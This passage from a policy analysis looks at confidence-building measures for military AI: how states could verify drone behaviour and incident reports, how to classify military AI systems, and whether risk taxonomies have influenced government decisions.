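Confidence-building measures work best when both governments would regret a clash, so they do little about deliberate attacks, armed groups or a race in which each side gains by moving faster.

They also give civilians little direct protection. Exchanges on legal reviews might improve targeting software, but neither army would have to change how it chose targets.

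### Unseen software and false explanations

Engineers can load new code into a drone without changing its appearance, so a declaration about its software is hard to check. Horowitz and Scharre argue that other states can observe how the drone behaves. If two states agree to keep uncrewed aircraft at least five kilometres from their border, radar can show whether they comply, regardless of what code the aircraft run.

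This is a good answer for routine flights in peacetime. It doesn't reveal how a drone would behave in a war, and it can't confirm that a human controls nuclear launches. On the nuclear pledge, Horowitz and Scharre argue that cheating by others would do little harm to a state that wanted human control for its own reasons. Cheating would do more harm to a state that gave up an automatic response only because its rival promised to do the same.

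States may also mislead each other about incidents, and even honest reports can be wrong. Puscas notes that under the Biological Weapons Convention, states have sometimes sent incorrect information because their agencies were short of time or failed to coordinate. Other states could easily mistake such an error for deception.

A shared record of incidents would make false explanations harder to sustain. Suppose it shows that a type of drone strays once in every 2,000 border flights, and that one state makes 1,000 such flights a year. That state should expect a stray about once every two years. If strays happen independently, the chance of three or more in a year is:

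1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5²/2) ≈ 1.4%

A third "malfunction" in the same year would therefore be suspicious. It wouldn't prove bad faith, because one faulty software update could send several drones off course. A government could also exaggerate its failures beforehand to create an excuse, but it would be telling its enemies and export customers that its drones were unreliable.

Openness can also expose weaknesses. If a government explains that its drone gets lost over cluttered terrain, the neighbour learns where to hide equipment. Miotto thinks rivals are unlikely to reveal such limits, which is another reason he prefers information about hardware. During the crossing, the operators could say only that the drone was unarmed, that its navigation had failed and which way it was heading. Leaving out the terrain would protect the secret but make the explanation less convincing. The neighbour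 could check the heading on radar but would have to trust the operators about the rest.

Finally, the categories overlap. The drone had a safety fault, its operators may have trusted it too much, and the neighbour may mistake it for an attacker. As with the runaway boat near the Chinese patrol ship, officers can't wait for a diagnosis before they send a warning. A procedure covering any uncrewed military aircraft that crosses the border without permission would avoid the delay.

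Governments can start developing confidence-building measures without perfect definitions. Participants in the 2024 consultation pointed out that states had done so for outer space without agreeing on what a space weapon is. The procedure for a stray drone requires even less agreement on definitions, because radar can usually show whether an aircraft has crossed a border.

### Naming the kind of system

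Some critics think the trouble starts with the term "military AI". Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that the term covers so many systems that criticism of one may not apply to another. They want researchers and policymakers to name the system and its use, and they offer a loose division of their own:

| Kind of system | Uses |
|---|---|
| Decision support | processing intelligence; recommending targets |
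| Autonomous targeting | completing an attack after losing contact; flying whole missions; coordinating swarms |
| Process optimisation | predicting maintenance needs; refuelling aircraft; running wargames |
| Military bureaucracy | searching regulations; writing reports and emails |

Their examples show why the differences matter. Face-recognition software may make more mistakes with some ethnic groups, while software that analyses radio conversations may misunderstand a local dialect. A less obvious problem affects maintenance software, which learns least about the faults that destroy aircraft because an aircraft lost in a crash may leave no data behind. People debating bias in military AI in general terms could easily overlook this problem.

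Wood and colleagues also question how well developers have prepared a South Korean anti-tank missile whose software learned from more than 800,000 images. For the drone, the important number is how many training images show cluttered terrain.

The drone doesn't fit neatly into Wood and colleagues' division. Its photographs support intelligence work, but the fault is in its navigation, and it selects no targets. They acknowledge that their list is incomplete. Their advice is still useful, because a tester can do much more with "vision-based navigation on an unarmed drone" than with "military AI". Diplomats have some reason to keep the broad term, since it lets them discuss drones and targeting software in the same meeting, but when they write a measure, they need to name the systems it covers.

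### Has a taxonomy changed a decision?

The clearest documented influence is within UNIDIR's own project, where Puscas's 2023 taxonomy provided a basis for discussing confidence-building measures at the institute's 2024 consultation. The taxonomy therefore helped shape a conversation with governments, which is different from causing a government to adopt a measure.

Horowitz and Scharre's proposed incidents agreement has also had a traceable effect. Shoker and colleagues quoted it in their discussion of incident sharing, and Founders Pledge made a $100,000 grant to explore whether such an agreement was feasible. The grant supported the 2023 workshop. But the proposal itself attracted the money, and a donor could have funded it without knowing how Horowitz and Scharre classified risks.

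Similar wording is much weaker evidence of influence. The General Assembly's resolutions name miscalculation, escalation and the spread of AI to non-state actors, which closely match half of Puscas's taxonomy. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in 2026 sounds a little like the incidents agreement. But China's 2021 position paper warned of miscalculation and escalation two years before Puscas published her taxonomy. Diplomats and researchers may have drawn on the same older vocabulary.

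Better evidence would be a negotiating record in which officials cite a taxonomy, or a budget that changes after they reclassify a risk. For example, an air force that had blamed operators for stray drones might move money from retraining to terrain tests after reclassifying the incidents as safety faults. An investigator would still need to check that officials hadn't chosen the new label to justify a decision they had already made.

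Categories written into agreements have more direct effects. In the Russian fighter's encounter with the uncrewed aircraft, for example, whether the pilot had broken the rules depended on whether the other aircraft had a crew. A researcher's taxonomy could have a similar effect if negotiators used its terms to define which incidents a state must report.
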